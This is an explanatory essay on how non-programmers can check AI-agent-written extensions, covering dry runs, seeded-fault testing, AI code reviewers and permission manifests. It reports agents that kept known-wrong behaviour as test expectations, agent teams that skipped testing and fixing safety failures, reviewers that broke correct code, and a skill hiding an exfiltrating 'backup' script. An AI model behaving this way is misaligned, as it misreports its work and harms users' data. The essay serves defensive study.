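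Approval prompts can also give users better information. Hossain and colleagues tested a prompt that repeated the user's original restriction, showed where the data came from and described the combined effect of the agent's steps in plain language. People who saw it approved 24% of the unsafe requests, compared with 55% of those who saw the ordinary prompt. They also refused more of the safe requests (14% against 8%) and took a median of 33 seconds instead of 16. A simple log of the same facts in time order reduced unsafe approvals to 33%, so most of the improvement seems to come from the information itself rather than how it is presented.

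That may be a good tradeoff for an important decision, but nobody will spend half a minute on every command. Each participant also made only 12 decisions, too few to show whether people would learn to ignore the better prompt as well. It therefore makes sense to keep such prompts for the few requests that could do lasting harm, which means that something other than the user has to identify those requests.

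For the receipt skill, a plan might read, "Save each receipt, file it by month, then clear the original from the inbox." The translator would have a fair chance of questioning the last step, especially if she had not already approved 40 other things that day. She would not learn from the plan how the script reads dates. And if the agent planned only to save the receipts, reviewing that plan would not protect her from a script that also deleted the e-mails.

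## Checking what an extension does instead of reading it

The translator can't tell from a plan how her script will read dates, but she can give it the Lisbon hotel bill and see which folder the bill ends up in. She then judges a filed receipt instead of code or a description of code, and she knows her own receipts well.

The simplest test is to run the extension on an example whose answer the user already knows. With a skill that sorts receipts, she can pick a receipt, decide where it belongs, and then run the skill on it. It's best to decide first, because a wrong answer already on the screen can look plausible.

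A dry run goes through the whole job without carrying it out and lists what the extension would change, including any files it would delete and messages it would send. A preview shows the finished result, such as the updated expenses sheet, before the agent saves it. In a trial on copies, the extension actually runs on duplicates, such as ten receipts forwarded to a spare mailbox.

A dry run's list of changes is only as reliable as whatever produces it. If the script prints its own list, the agent that wrote the script also decided what to include, and it could omit the deletions just as it could in an explanation. It's safer if the program running the agent intercepts and records every change the script attempts. A trial on copies takes longer to set up, but the translator can inspect the results herself.

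### Who knows the right answer

Every test needs a test oracle, which *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) defines as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour. The test oracle problem is that a reliable one is often missing. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) gives the example of a function that checks whether a year is a leap year. If the function reports that 1900 wasn't one, a tester has to know the leap-year rule for century years to judge the answer.

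When nobody has written down what a program should do, the last source to consult is a person, who may know expectations and customs in the field that no document records. The translator is well placed to help here because she knows that she was in Lisbon in April and whether she wants to keep the original e-mails.

Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. A user who was both would have a detection rate of 100% and no false alarms. Real users make mistakes, and most of these are failures of soundness. According to the survey *End User Software Engineering*, between 5% and 23% of people's judgements about values in their spreadsheets were wrong, and people were much more likely to accept a wrong value than to reject a right one. An agent should therefore give more weight to one "that's wrong" from the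 translator than to nine ticks.

She also may not know exactly what a hotel bill in euros came to at the exchange rate on the day she paid. But she can check whether results relate to each other as they should, and Mughal and Bilal describe several tests that don't require knowing the exact answer. If she runs the skill twice on the same mail, the second run shouldn't add anything to the sheet. If she adds a receipt for 40 euros, the total should rise by the value of 40 euros. Her mailbox should contain as many e-mails after the run as before, and checking this would expose flaw B even if she had never suspected the script of deleting anything.

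### A dry run on ten receipts

Suppose the translator does a dry run on ten recent receipts, and the program records every change the skill attempts. Four of the ten rows might look like this.

| Receipt | Date printed on it | Date the script read | Intended changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel, Lisbon | 03/04/2026 | 4 March 2026 | Save under March, add to sheet, delete e-mail |
| Taxi, Lisbon | 04/04/2026 | 4 April 2026 | Save under April, add to sheet, delete e-mail |
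| Restaurant, Porto | 25/04/2026 | 25 April 2026 | Save under April, add to sheet, delete e-mail |
| Printer ink, at home | 04/28/2026 | 28 April 2026 | Save under April, add to sheet, delete e-mail |

Flaw A is visible in the first row, where the translator can see a hotel stay in the wrong month.

The other two Portuguese bills look fine. The taxi's date is the same in either order, and there is no month 25, so the script tried the other order for the restaurant. (A cruder script might stop with an error, which she would also notice.) The flaw only affects bills whose day is 12 or lower and differs from the month. That is 132 days a year, or 36%. If *n* of her ten receipts put the day first and their dates are random, the chance that at least one shows the flaw is

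1 − (1 − 0.36)^*n*.

The chance is 36% for one such receipt, 74% for three and 89% for five. Ten receipts from her own country would never show the problem. A random sample also easily misses uncommon problems. If the skill mishandles one receipt in 20, ten random receipts will all come out right about 60% of the time. She should therefore choose awkward receipts, such as several from abroad, a refund, and an e-mail with two bills attached.

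Flaw B appears in every row only because this dry run records changes to the mailbox as well as new files; a list of filed receipts would omit it. "Delete e-mail" comes at the end of a long cell, so it would be better to put "10 e-mails to delete" at the top. A trial on copies would also reveal the flaw if the translator opened the spare mailbox afterwards and found it empty. Neither the dry run nor the trial would reveal the flaw if the deletion came later, as with the earlier pair of extensions that waited 30 days before deleting anything marked "filed".

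The dry run doesn't show flaw C. If all ten receipts fit the rules, the agent has no reason to add a new rule. If one doesn't fit, the list may include a new rule, which may be sensible. But the list can't include rules the agent may add later, so the translator still has to find this flaw in the instructions.

### A healthcare platform built without reading the code

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes an operator with no formal training in software engineering who relied on this kind of checking for a much larger system. She used coding agents to build a platform for a healthcare practice. The platform helped with note-taking, scheduling and payroll, and handled access control, backups and audits in the background. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her in June and August 2026 and, where they could, checked her account against six months of project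 records, including decision logs and incident reports.

The operator described a feature, then approved or revised the agent's proposed approach. Once the agent had written the code, the change had to pass the project's tests and a review by a separate agent. It then went to staging, a private copy of the platform, where the operator tried it herself. Nothing reached the live platform without her approval. The agents could use test data and the staging copy, but the system's design and file permissions blocked them from accessing the live platform's data, so a bad change could fail in staging without damaging the practice's real records.

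At the end of a session, an agent could also propose lessons for later sessions, and only the ones she approved became part of the project's standing instructions. Approving a lesson in this way is very close to approving a skill. Ferris and Bonilla found that she controlled the agents mainly at the points where their work became permanent or had real consequences.

Staging worked well for pages and workflows that she could try. The clearest failures came from checks on things she couldn't see.

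- Several backup monitors confirmed that intermediate steps had happened but never established that a usable backup existed.
- An audit stopped running without reporting a failure.
- A report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result, so missing checks disappeared from the total.
- A monitor mistook legitimate long-running work for a failure and repeatedly attempted an automated repair, which disrupted the service.

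A report that counts only the checks that ran can give a misleading pass rate. Suppose 100 checks should run, but 20 never start and 76 of the other 80 pass. The report would give a pass rate of 95%, although only 76 of the 100 checks passed.

Ferris and Bonilla also compared the project's checks with four outside security references that nobody had consulted when creating the checks, including a list of common web security risks and the security rule in US health-privacy law. The checks covered 69 of 84 items (82%). This is a good result for checks that came largely from incidents and reviews. But an item counted as covered if the project had a check for it, and the backup monitors were checks too. The references are also public, so the models may have learned them in training. Ferris and Bonilla don't treat the result as proof that the platform is secure.

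This is a single case, and the operator helped create both the platform and the method for supervising it, so her account may be too favourable. The study had no comparison project and doesn't report how many faults she caught or missed in staging, so it can't show that her method reduced defects or would work for someone else. She also put in far more effort than most people would for a receipt skill. The case does show that someone without software training can set up a process in which refusing a change stops it before it does any harm.

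### Effects the user can't see

The translator can open the PDF folders, the expenses sheet and her inbox. But she can't see whether the script has sent copies of her receipts to another computer, and she may not notice if last night's run never started. She depends on other software to report either problem.

She can make some hidden effects visible. For example, she can ask the agent to restore one file from a backup into a new folder and then open it herself, instead of trusting a message that the backup succeeded. This tests the outcome she cares about, which the monitors in the case study didn't do.

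Better reports can help users catch other problems. "11 receipts filed successfully" looks fine even if 12 arrived. "12 arrived, 11 filed, 1 not handled" shows that one was missed, and the user can compare the first number with her inbox. The report should also arrive when there was nothing to file, so that she notices if it stops coming. It should include any problem the monitor finds, but the agent should not attempt a drastic repair in response, because the monitor may be wrong.

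Even a good report can't show her that no data left her computer. For effects like this, limiting what the skill can access is more reliable than looking for signs of misuse.

### Breaking the extension on purpose

The agent will probably edit the receipt script again, and the translator won't want to repeat her trial each time. She can ask the agent to turn the trial into automated tests that compare the script's results with the right answers, but then she has to rely on tests that she can't read either.

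The healthcare operator had the same problem. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told Ferris and Bonilla. Her project deliberately recreated specific failures, called seeded faults, to confirm that its tests caught them. Here is how that would work for the receipt skill once the agent has corrected the date problem.

1. Run the test on the working skill. It checks that the Lisbon bill goes under April, and it passes.
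2. Make a copy of the skill and have the agent break the copy in one specific way, for example by swapping the day and month.
3. Run the test on the broken copy. It should fail. If it passes, it isn't really checking the date, and the agent needs to fix the test.
4. Restore the original and run the test again. It should pass, which confirms that the seeded fault caused the failure and that no broken code remains.

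The translator can then ask for a different fault, such as deleting the e-mail after saving the receipt. Programmers usually call this mutation testing. Barnes (2026), in *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*, prefers "falsification test" because the changes are deliberate. Barnes considers it especially important when one agent writes both the code and the tests, then judges whether the tests are good enough.

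In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) give an example close to the translator's skill. They asked agents to write tests for a function that processes incoming mail, then replaced the function with one that did nothing. The test by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 still passed because it used messages that had already been read, which the function was supposed to leave unchanged. A better test used messages that the function should mark as read, delete or move, so an empty function would fail it.

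Raghavendra and colleagues found that agents usually test what a function should do, and rarely test what it should not do or what should stay unchanged. Such tests would miss Flaw B, because a test that only checks for the saved PDF will pass even though the original e-mail disappears.

Agents' tests can still be better than the ones people write. For *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?* (2026), Pasternak, Langley and colleagues removed the human-written tests from 240 open-source projects and had three coding agents write new ones. On average, the agents' tests caught 72% to 82% of deliberately inserted faults, compared with 62.5% for the originals. Between 8% and 14% of the agents' tests still passed after the code inside the functions they tested was removed, but so did 11% of the human-written ones.

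Those agents could read the code they were testing. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) gave agents only a detailed description of what each of 165 programs should do. Each seeded fault broke a single requirement, which probably made it harder to catch than a random small edit. The best agent, using Claude Opus 5, caught 55.5% of the faults. Yet 96% of its tests were valid, meaning that a correct program passed them, and the programs it wrote from the same descriptions passed 92% of the reference tests. So a program can pass a long list of sensible tests that leave many requirements unchecked. Newer models may do better, but a user can find out how good a particular set of tests is by seeding faults.

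### Mistakes shared by the code and its test

An agent that bases a test on its own code may copy a mistake into the expected answer. Mughal and Bilal point out that such a test can catch later changes but not an existing bug. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured this effect with older models on real-world code in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*. The models' tests detected 13.5% of the bugs when the models were given correct code, compared with 7.1% when they were given faulty code.

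Newer agents still have this problem. Pasternak and colleagues examined 675 runs by OpenAI's Codex and found that in 11.1% of them, the final tests contained expectations that were wrong or too weak for their purpose. In some cases, the agent had identified the code's behaviour as wrong but kept it as the expected result.

Seeded faults don't solve this. Suppose the agent tests the original, flawed script and records March as the right month for the Lisbon bill. The test passes on that script, fails when someone deliberately breaks the date reading, and passes again after the restoration, even though the bill is still in the wrong month. A seeded fault can show that the test responds to a change, but only the translator can say that the bill belongs in April.

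She should therefore write down her ten receipts and their correct months before the agent writes any tests. Huang and colleagues found that adding a plain-language description of the task improved bug detection, which is some evidence for giving the agent more than the code.

She can also check that the tests use her list. If she changes "April" to "May" for the Lisbon bill and the test still passes, the test isn't using her answer. This takes no programming, and she doesn't have to trust the agent to break its own code properly.

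Seeded faults can give ambiguous results because, as Barnes notes, deliberately broken code sometimes still produces the expected outcome. If the agent changes the order in which the script saves two receipts, both still end up in the right folder, so the test should pass. Without reading the code, the translator may not be able to tell a harmless change from a weak test. She can avoid most of this ambiguity by asking for faults whose effects she could see for herself, such as a wrong month or a missing e-mail.

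### Evidence that suits the user and the task

People often check AI-written code by trying it, but they don't always choose a check that suits the task. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 researchers' accounts of using AI for programming, collected in 2025. About 53% mentioned running the code, 3% automated tests, and 2% review by another person. The researchers' confidence in their own checking wasn't reliably related to the method they used, but was more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in themselves. Someone who has run a script once may therefore feel as sure as someone who has tested it properly.

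Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose in their position paper, *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, that agents should produce evidence suited to the user and the task. They argue that tests written together with the code aren't independent evidence, and that users then have to check whether the tests match what they wanted. Unit tests, which check small parts of a program separately, can be a particularly poor fit for people without technical training. An agent could instead show a picture of a web page, or summarise how an analysis handled missing data. For the receipt skill, the dry-run table would suit the translator, while a programmer might prefer a diff.

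This seems right, but the paper is an argument, not an experiment. It defines verifiability as how closely a person's verdicts agree with the truth, and suggests accuracy as one measure of it. Accuracy would mislead when bad extensions are rare, because a user who approved everything would still nearly always be right. Wang and colleagues also leave open how to evaluate such evidence and how much of it people can take in before their judgement suffers.

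If the agent chooses what to show, it may leave out the deletions again. The program running the agent should always list certain changes, such as deletions, payments and outgoing messages, and let the agent choose how to present the rest.

Some tasks are also hard to rehearse. Wang and colleagues mention agents that unlock a front door or turn on a stove, where reverting the code doesn't undo the damage. A dry run can show that the agent is set to unlock the door at six, and the user can judge whether she asked for that, but it can't show who will be outside at the time.

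## Using other AI agents as reviewers

A dry run shows what the receipt script does with the receipts the translator chose, but it reveals little about the rest of the 140 lines. The obvious candidate for reading those is a reviewing agent, a second AI agent whose job is to find problems in the code the first one wrote. A reviewing agent checked every change in the healthcare operator's project. Auto mode, which checks Claude Code's commands, is similar, but it judges single actions as they come up, while a reviewing agent reads a whole extension before the user approves it.

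### How the arrangement works

For the receipt skill, the steps would be as follows.

1. The first agent writes the skill and leaves it inactive.
2. The program running the agent opens a new session for the reviewing agent, which may use the same model or a different one.
3. The reviewing agent receives the translator's request in her own words, the SKILL.md file and the script. It doesn't receive the conversation in which the first agent wrote them.
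4. It reads everything, perhaps runs the script on copies, and lists the problems it finds.
5. The list goes straight to the translator, without a summary by the first agent.
6. The first agent corrects what she wants corrected, and a new reviewing agent checks the result.

Leaving out the conversation should help, because it is full of the author's reasons for thinking the code is right, but the measured benefit is small. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had models review 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. Each review's score combined the share of errors it found with the share of its findings that were correct. Reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6%, and reviews in the original conversation scored 27.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. A second pass in the same conversation did clearly worse, at 21.7%. Starting a fresh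 session takes almost no effort, so it is still a sensible precaution.

Including the request gives the reviewer an outside statement of what the code should do. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that without one, a reviewer can only check the code against itself. That check could miss Flaw B, the deletion of the original e-mails, because the code works exactly as written. A reviewer with the request can at least point out that it doesn't mention deleting anything.

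*From Static to Dynamic* (2026) found that models reviewing a change over several rounds kept reporting defects that were already fixed and lost track of others that remained. Keeping a written list of open problems outside any conversation would make both mistakes easier to notice.

### The case for ending human review

In *The End of Code Review* (June 2026), Monperrus argues that projects should no longer require a person to review agent-written code. The paper reports no new experiment, and the studies of review it relies on mostly date from 2015 to 2023, so its premises need testing against newer evidence.

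**Monperrus argues that agents can serve every goal of review more cheaply than people.** He lists these goals as finding defects, enforcing style, spreading knowledge and keeping a team aware of changes. Much of his evidence is that agents can repair most of the bugs in a well-known benchmark, but repairing a reported bug is easier than noticing an unreported one. The newer results below support him on defects better than his own citations do. The case is weaker for the other goals. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), by Newman, Bird and colleagues, surveyed 2,590 developers at one large company. Of those asked whether reviewing now felt less like mentoring, 62% agreed and 19% disagreed. This matters little to the translator, who has no colleagues to mentor.

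**When non-experts review an agent's code, like the translator reading Python, they provide little more than the appearance of assurance.** The code looks right, the tests pass, and real scrutiny takes too long, so they approve it. This fits much of the evidence on attention and habituation. Professional reviewers provide more than that, since even the best agent in the largest recent test missed a fifth of the bugs that human reviewers had caught.

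**Human review can't keep up.** Newman and colleagues' respondents mostly agree: 56% said AI-assisted writing had made it harder to keep up with reviews, and 22% said it had become easier. But developers who used AI for reviewing reported slightly more difficulty than the others, perhaps because overloaded people are more likely to turn to it. Most respondents (89%) also checked whether AI comments were valid, which takes time. Monperrus would presumably reply that he wants to abolish this arrangement, in which humans still check the AI's reviews.

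He still leaves some decisions to people, including those about high-risk changes and those that depend on "requirements that no agent has been given access to". The second exception covers much of what a personal agent does. For example, if the translator never said whether she wants her original e-mails, no agent has been given that requirement.

Monperrus also answers two relevant objections. The first is that agents may silently approve code with defects. He would require several agents to review the code and all agree, and would train them to admit uncertainty. The second is that agents may share blind spots, particularly when the same family of models writes and reviews the code. He concedes this for security flaws and proposes specialised security models, which would not help with errors such as a misread hotel bill.

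Other practitioners are divided about automated review. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, used language models to sort the views in 3,100 articles and Reddit threads, then built a theory from them largely by hand. Only three of the theory's 67 cause-and-effect relationships were contested, and two of those concern how automated review affects the quality and security of code. One writer said a commercial tool caught about 82% of planted bugs. Another said such tools catch style issues but miss faults that appear only under heavy load. Others wanted agents to check routine changes and people to approve sensitive ones. These are opinions, and some come from companies with products to sell.

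In Agarwal and colleagues' sample of public projects, no person had reviewed over half of the accepted agent-written changes in mid-2025. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for human-written changes. The share depends on definitions, such as whether the person who gave the agent its task counts as a reviewer.

### How many defects AI reviewers find

AI reviewers improved quickly during 2026. In *SWE-PRBench* (March 2026), no model found more than 31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 changes that had each introduced a known bug, and the best systems found about a third of the bugs. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with newer models on 1,000 changes from 98 public projects. Claude Opus 5 named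 the known bug among its first five findings in 71.9% of cases. Opus 4.6, which is about five months older, did so in 47.7%.

Better models probably explain most of the gap between the last two tests, because the tests seem about equally hard. Pereira and colleagues' test used only bugs discovered after the project had accepted the change. GPT-5-mini found 34% of those bugs and 33% of the bugs of that kind in Yang and colleagues' test. Newer models have come out since, so current detection rates may well be higher than 72%.

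Yang and colleagues tested the agents under fairly realistic conditions. Nobody told the agents that the change contained a bug, and the median change was 189 lines, a little longer than the receipt script. A review by Opus 5 took about ten minutes and cost about $3, less than the translator would probably have to pay a programmer.

Agents have some of the same weaknesses as people. They found fewer bugs in larger changes, and fewer when spotting the bug required knowledge from outside the diff. Detection fell by up to 25.5% on a company's private code, where bugs requiring outside knowledge were more common. Spotting Flaw A partly requires such knowledge, because the script doesn't include the fact that the translator stays in Lisbon hotels.

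Across six leading models, agents opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs but diagnosed it in only 56.2%. In a few cases they took a comment describing what the code should do as evidence that it did. They ran code in only about 8% of their steps. The translator could ask her reviewing agent to run the script on copies of her ten receipts and compare the results with the months she wrote down. This would expose flaw A without requiring the agent to guess where she travels.

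An AI reviewer can make mostly useful comments and still miss important defects. In Pereira and colleagues' test of Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product from Google, 78% of its comments were useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known bugs.

### False alarms and unnecessary repairs

Every change in Yang and colleagues' test had a bug, so the test can't show how often agents object to sound code. Other results suggest that they often do. In Song's experiment, about 70% of the findings by the best reviewer, GPT-5.4, matched none of the planted errors, although some may have been real defects. According to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, projects adopted 16.6% of AI agents' code suggestions, a significantly lower rate than for people's suggestions, although a project can also turn down a correct suggestion.

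Asking for a more thorough review has drawbacks. When Yang and colleagues asked one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for more comprehensive findings, its detection rate rose by about five percentage points, but its lists also became about 50% longer. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that asking a model to explain its verdict and propose fixes can make it fault correct code more often.

False alarms do the most harm when the reviewer also rewrites the code. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two models wrote solutions to 116 programming problems, and a reviewer that couldn't run code then kept or replaced each solution.

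| Writer | Reviewer | Wrong solutions fixed | Correct solutions broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

In the last row, the reviewer broke only 12% of the correct solutions, but so many solutions were correct to begin with that it broke more than it fixed. When the authoring agent writes better code, a reviewer has fewer mistakes to fix and more working code to break. As models improve, there is more reason for the reviewing agent to report problems and wait until the user or a test has confirmed them before changing the code.

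### People working with an AI reviewer

An early experiment gave reason to hope that people and AI reviewers would do better together. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise AI-written code. People working with this critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, but reported fewer imaginary ones.

Later evidence is less encouraging. Yang and colleagues describe a controlled study in which expert developers received AI-written reviews. The reviews drew their attention to particular places in the code, which led them to find a larger number of minor problems but not of serious ones. The reviews also didn't save the developers time or make them more confident.

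Yang and colleagues also calculate that people and the best agent would together catch 82.1% of the bugs in their benchmark, compared with 71.9% for the agent alone and 50% for people alone. People score 50% because half of the bugs in the benchmark were ones that human reviewers had already caught. The combined figure comes from adding the bugs that only the agent found, not from observing people work with the agent. The calculation assumes that people with an AI reviewer would still find everything they would have found alone, and would act on every correct finding.

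Professional developers have doubts about the first assumption. Of those Newman and colleagues asked, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and only 4% said it had lowered it. Yet 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after they had relied on AI. The developers suggested remedies for most of the problems with AI reviewers, but not for overreliance.

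The translator can't find problems in the Python code herself, so relying on a reviewer can't make her worse at it. The second assumption matters more for her, since a correct finding does no good if she dismisses it. Unlike the agent, though, she can tell at once when an objection rests on a misunderstanding of what she wants.

### When both reviewers miss the same defect

Monperrus's remedy for missed defects is to add more agents. How much a second agent helps depends on whether it finds what the first one missed. The chance that both miss a defect is

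(first reviewer's miss rate) × (second reviewer's miss rate on what the first missed).

Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 20% of defects. If their misses are independent, the second also misses 20% of what got past the first, so 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% of defects get past both. If they share blind spots, the second might miss 70% of what the first missed, so 0.20 × 0.70 = 14% get past both. The second reviewer misses 20% of all defects in both cases, so its overall score doesn't show whether it shares the first's blind spots.

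In Song's experiment, the two reviewers missed the same errors only modestly more often than they would have by chance. In one set of reviews, Claude Opus 4.6, the model that had produced the material, missed 94 of the 150 planted errors, and GPT-5.4 missed 86. Both missed 65 of the errors (43%), compared with the 36% expected if reviewers with the same miss rates had erred independently.

Using a different model for the second review still helped. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 missed 57% of the errors, while the mixed pair missed 43%. However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one. Yang and colleagues found no advantage in mixing models. Combining reviews from three different models caught slightly fewer bugs than combining three reviews from GPT-5.6 Sol, and each combination cost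 more than three times as much as a single review.

Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer tended to make the same errors, and so did models that were individually more accurate. That study mainly used multiple-choice questions, so the effect may differ in code review.

Two agents can also share a mistake because they received the same incomplete information. If the translator asked her agent to "get the receipts out of my inbox", the author and the reviewer might both conclude that she wanted the e-mails deleted. A third agent reading the same sentence would probably agree. Adding "keep all the original e-mails" to the request would help more than adding another model.

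### Agents that leave the checking to others

When several agents share a job, each may check less than it would alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager split the work among eight programmers. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was meant to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice.

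Programs written by teams of agents missed far more sepsis cases than those written by single agents. The share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower with Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, and 36 points lower with Opus 4.7, but almost the same with one weaker model. Teams were less likely to test the finished program, discover that it missed patients, and fix the problem once they knew. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in an emergency.

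The researchers tried giving each programmer a separate reviewer, having programmers review each other, and having the manager review the work, but none of these ordinary kinds of review reliably closed the gap. Telling the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system didn't reliably close it either. The best arrangement made one agent responsible for the safety of the finished program, with the power to change any part of it, and had the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements before dividing the work.

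A second task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. The gaps were smaller there, and diffusion of responsibility explained them less well, but the same combination again worked best. All the agents were Claude models, and both tasks required a choice between safety and a business goal, which a receipt skill rarely does.

The finding is still relevant to the earlier example of two extensions that each looked harmless but together deleted the translator's receipts. A reviewing agent that sees one extension at a time could approve both. She would do better to make one agent responsible for how all her extensions work together and give it a short list of things that must never happen, such as losing an original receipt. She could let it block extensions but not rewrite them.

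### What is left for the user

The choice of reviewer matters. In Song's experiment, a cheap model from a different developer did no better than the original model reviewing its own work. The translator can't judge models by reading their comments, but she can follow Pereira and colleagues' advice to test a reviewer on known defects. She could have her agent add three faults to a copy of the skill, then count how many the reviewing agent reports. A test with only three faults is crude, but a reviewer that misses all of them is not worth using.

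She also has to understand the findings. "Line 88 removes the message object after the write" is no use to her, but she can make a decision based on "After saving a receipt, the script deletes the e-mail, and your request doesn't mention deleting." The reviewer's severity ratings don't help her much in deciding which findings to believe. In Song's experiment, the reviewers from other developers rated 70% of their correct findings as major or critical, but also 55% of the findings that matched no planted error.

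When the two agents disagree, she first needs to know what kind of disagreement it is. If the reviewer says that the script misreads Portuguese dates and the agent that wrote it denies this, she can run the script on the Lisbon bill and check the date. If they disagree about whether to delete the e-mails, no test will settle it, and neither agent is better placed to decide than she is. The hardest disagreements are about things she can neither see nor judge, such as whether the script stores her mail password safely. She can ask a third agent, but it may miss the same problems as one of the others. If she can manage without the extension, refusing it may be wiser.

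Finally, the user has to decide how much risk to accept. If 10% of her agent's extensions are flawed and a reviewing agent finds 72% of the flaws, about 3% of the extensions she approves will still be flawed. This assumes she rejects every extension in which the reviewer finds a real flaw and approves every sound one. A 3% rate may be fine for a skill that sorts copies of receipts but far too high for one that pays invoices.

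Flaw C also requires the translator to make a decision about future changes. A reviewing agent can easily report that the skill may write its own rules, and she may reasonably accept that for convenience. But a review in June doesn't cover a rule the agent adds in November. If she wants the reviewing agent to see that rule, the program has to start a new review whenever the skill file changes.

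## Limiting what an extension can do so that less needs review

Human review, tests and reviewing agents are all ways to check whether the receipt script is correct. The translator can also check what the script can access. If it cannot delete e-mail, nobody has to search the code for a line that tries to.

She is much better able to answer this question than to judge whether the code is correct, because she can decide whether a skill may delete her e-mail without understanding 140 lines of Python. She only has to know what she wants. The list of files and accounts a skill can reach also stays short even if the skill grows to 3,000 lines.

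The principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975, is that a program should have only the access its job requires. In Li and colleagues' terms, the aim is to shrink *A*, everything the agent can do, to *D*, what the skill declares. This requires a manifest that states *D* and a sandbox or similar barrier that enforces it. Without enforcement, the user has to trust the agent that wrote the code to have kept it within the manifest.

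### Five steps from draft to use

An admission process is a fixed series of checks that an extension must pass before the agent can use it. For the receipt skill, it could work like this.

1. **Draft.** The agent writes the skill and its manifest in a separate area, away from the translator's real mail and files.
2. **Compare.** A checker works out what the code can do and compares that with the manifest. If the script deletes mail and the manifest doesn't list deletion, the skill goes back to the agent.
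3. **Ask.** The translator sees only the authority she hasn't already granted.
4. **Enforce.** Whenever the skill runs, the system blocks anything outside the grant.
5. **Undo.** The system keeps earlier versions and a record of changes, so that she can reverse a bad decision.

Asking a user only about new authority could save her a lot of reading. If 40 of her agent's next 50 extensions need no new authority, she has ten decisions to make and can spend five times as long on each. The other 40 may still contain mistakes, but these can only affect things she has already given them access to.

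*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the most complete version of this process, as part of a proposed operating system for agents. The researchers haven't built it or measured anything. In their design, an agent may draft a skill, but before any agent can use it, the skill must have a manifest, pass a check of that manifest against its code, pass tests and be signed. It then runs in an enclosure that contains only the means to do what the manifest declares. If the manifest doesn't mention the network, for example, the enclosure contains nothing that can open a connection. The drawback is that existing software would not run there without changes.

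Zhao and colleagues also explain that comparing the code with the manifest will miss some mismatches, because no program can work out in advance everything that arbitrary code will do. The limits therefore have to be enforced while the skill runs.

*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is a working system that adds such limits to existing agents. Its manifest sets each permission, such as reading files or posting to the web, to allow, ask or refuse. A permission can also have conditions, such as applying only to a single folder. SkillGuard intercepts each action the agent requests and checks it against the manifest. Before the agent runs a script, a small second agent reads it and lists the permissions the script needs. If that analysis fails, SkillGuard blocks the script.

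In one example, an attacker has added an instruction to a skill for editing Word documents. The instruction is to run a "backup" script, which really sends the document to the attacker's server. SkillGuard finds that the script needs to post to the web, which the manifest doesn't list, and stops the script.

*TRUSS* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2027), a paper for a conference next July, describes another working system, which mainly checks a skill before anyone uses it. A checker first inspects the skill's files against nine safety rules. An agent then tries the skill in a disposable sandbox with invented data and imitation web services. The sandbox blocks and records forbidden actions, and it contains fake secrets that reveal whether the skill leaks information. A language model uses the record to repair the skill, and each repaired version goes through all the checks again.

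None of the three covers the whole process in working form.

| Step | AgenticOS | SkillGuard | TRUSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft the skill and manifest | Proposed | Researchers wrote the manifests | Built, but with no manifest for the user |
| Compare code and claims | Proposed | Built, just before a script runs | Built, with a trial run |
| Ask the user | Proposed for risky actions | Built, but tested without users | Absent |
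| Enforce limits in daily use | Proposed | Built | Absent |
| Undo | Proposed only as withdrawal of a skill | Absent | Absent |

### What SkillGuard and TRUSS achieved in tests

Pan and colleagues tested SkillGuard on 50 skills with three coding agents. Each skill had a harmless version and two versions with a malicious instruction, which was disguised as part of the job in one and inserted bluntly in the other. SkillGuard reduced the success rate of disguised attacks from 35.3% to 20.7% and of blunt attacks from 36.7% to 18.0%.

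The agents also completed fewer of their legitimate tasks, 80.6% instead of 87.1%. The entire drop came from one agent, Codex CLI, which finished 32 of 41 tasks instead of 40. Pan and colleagues suggest that some manifests lacked permissions the tasks needed.

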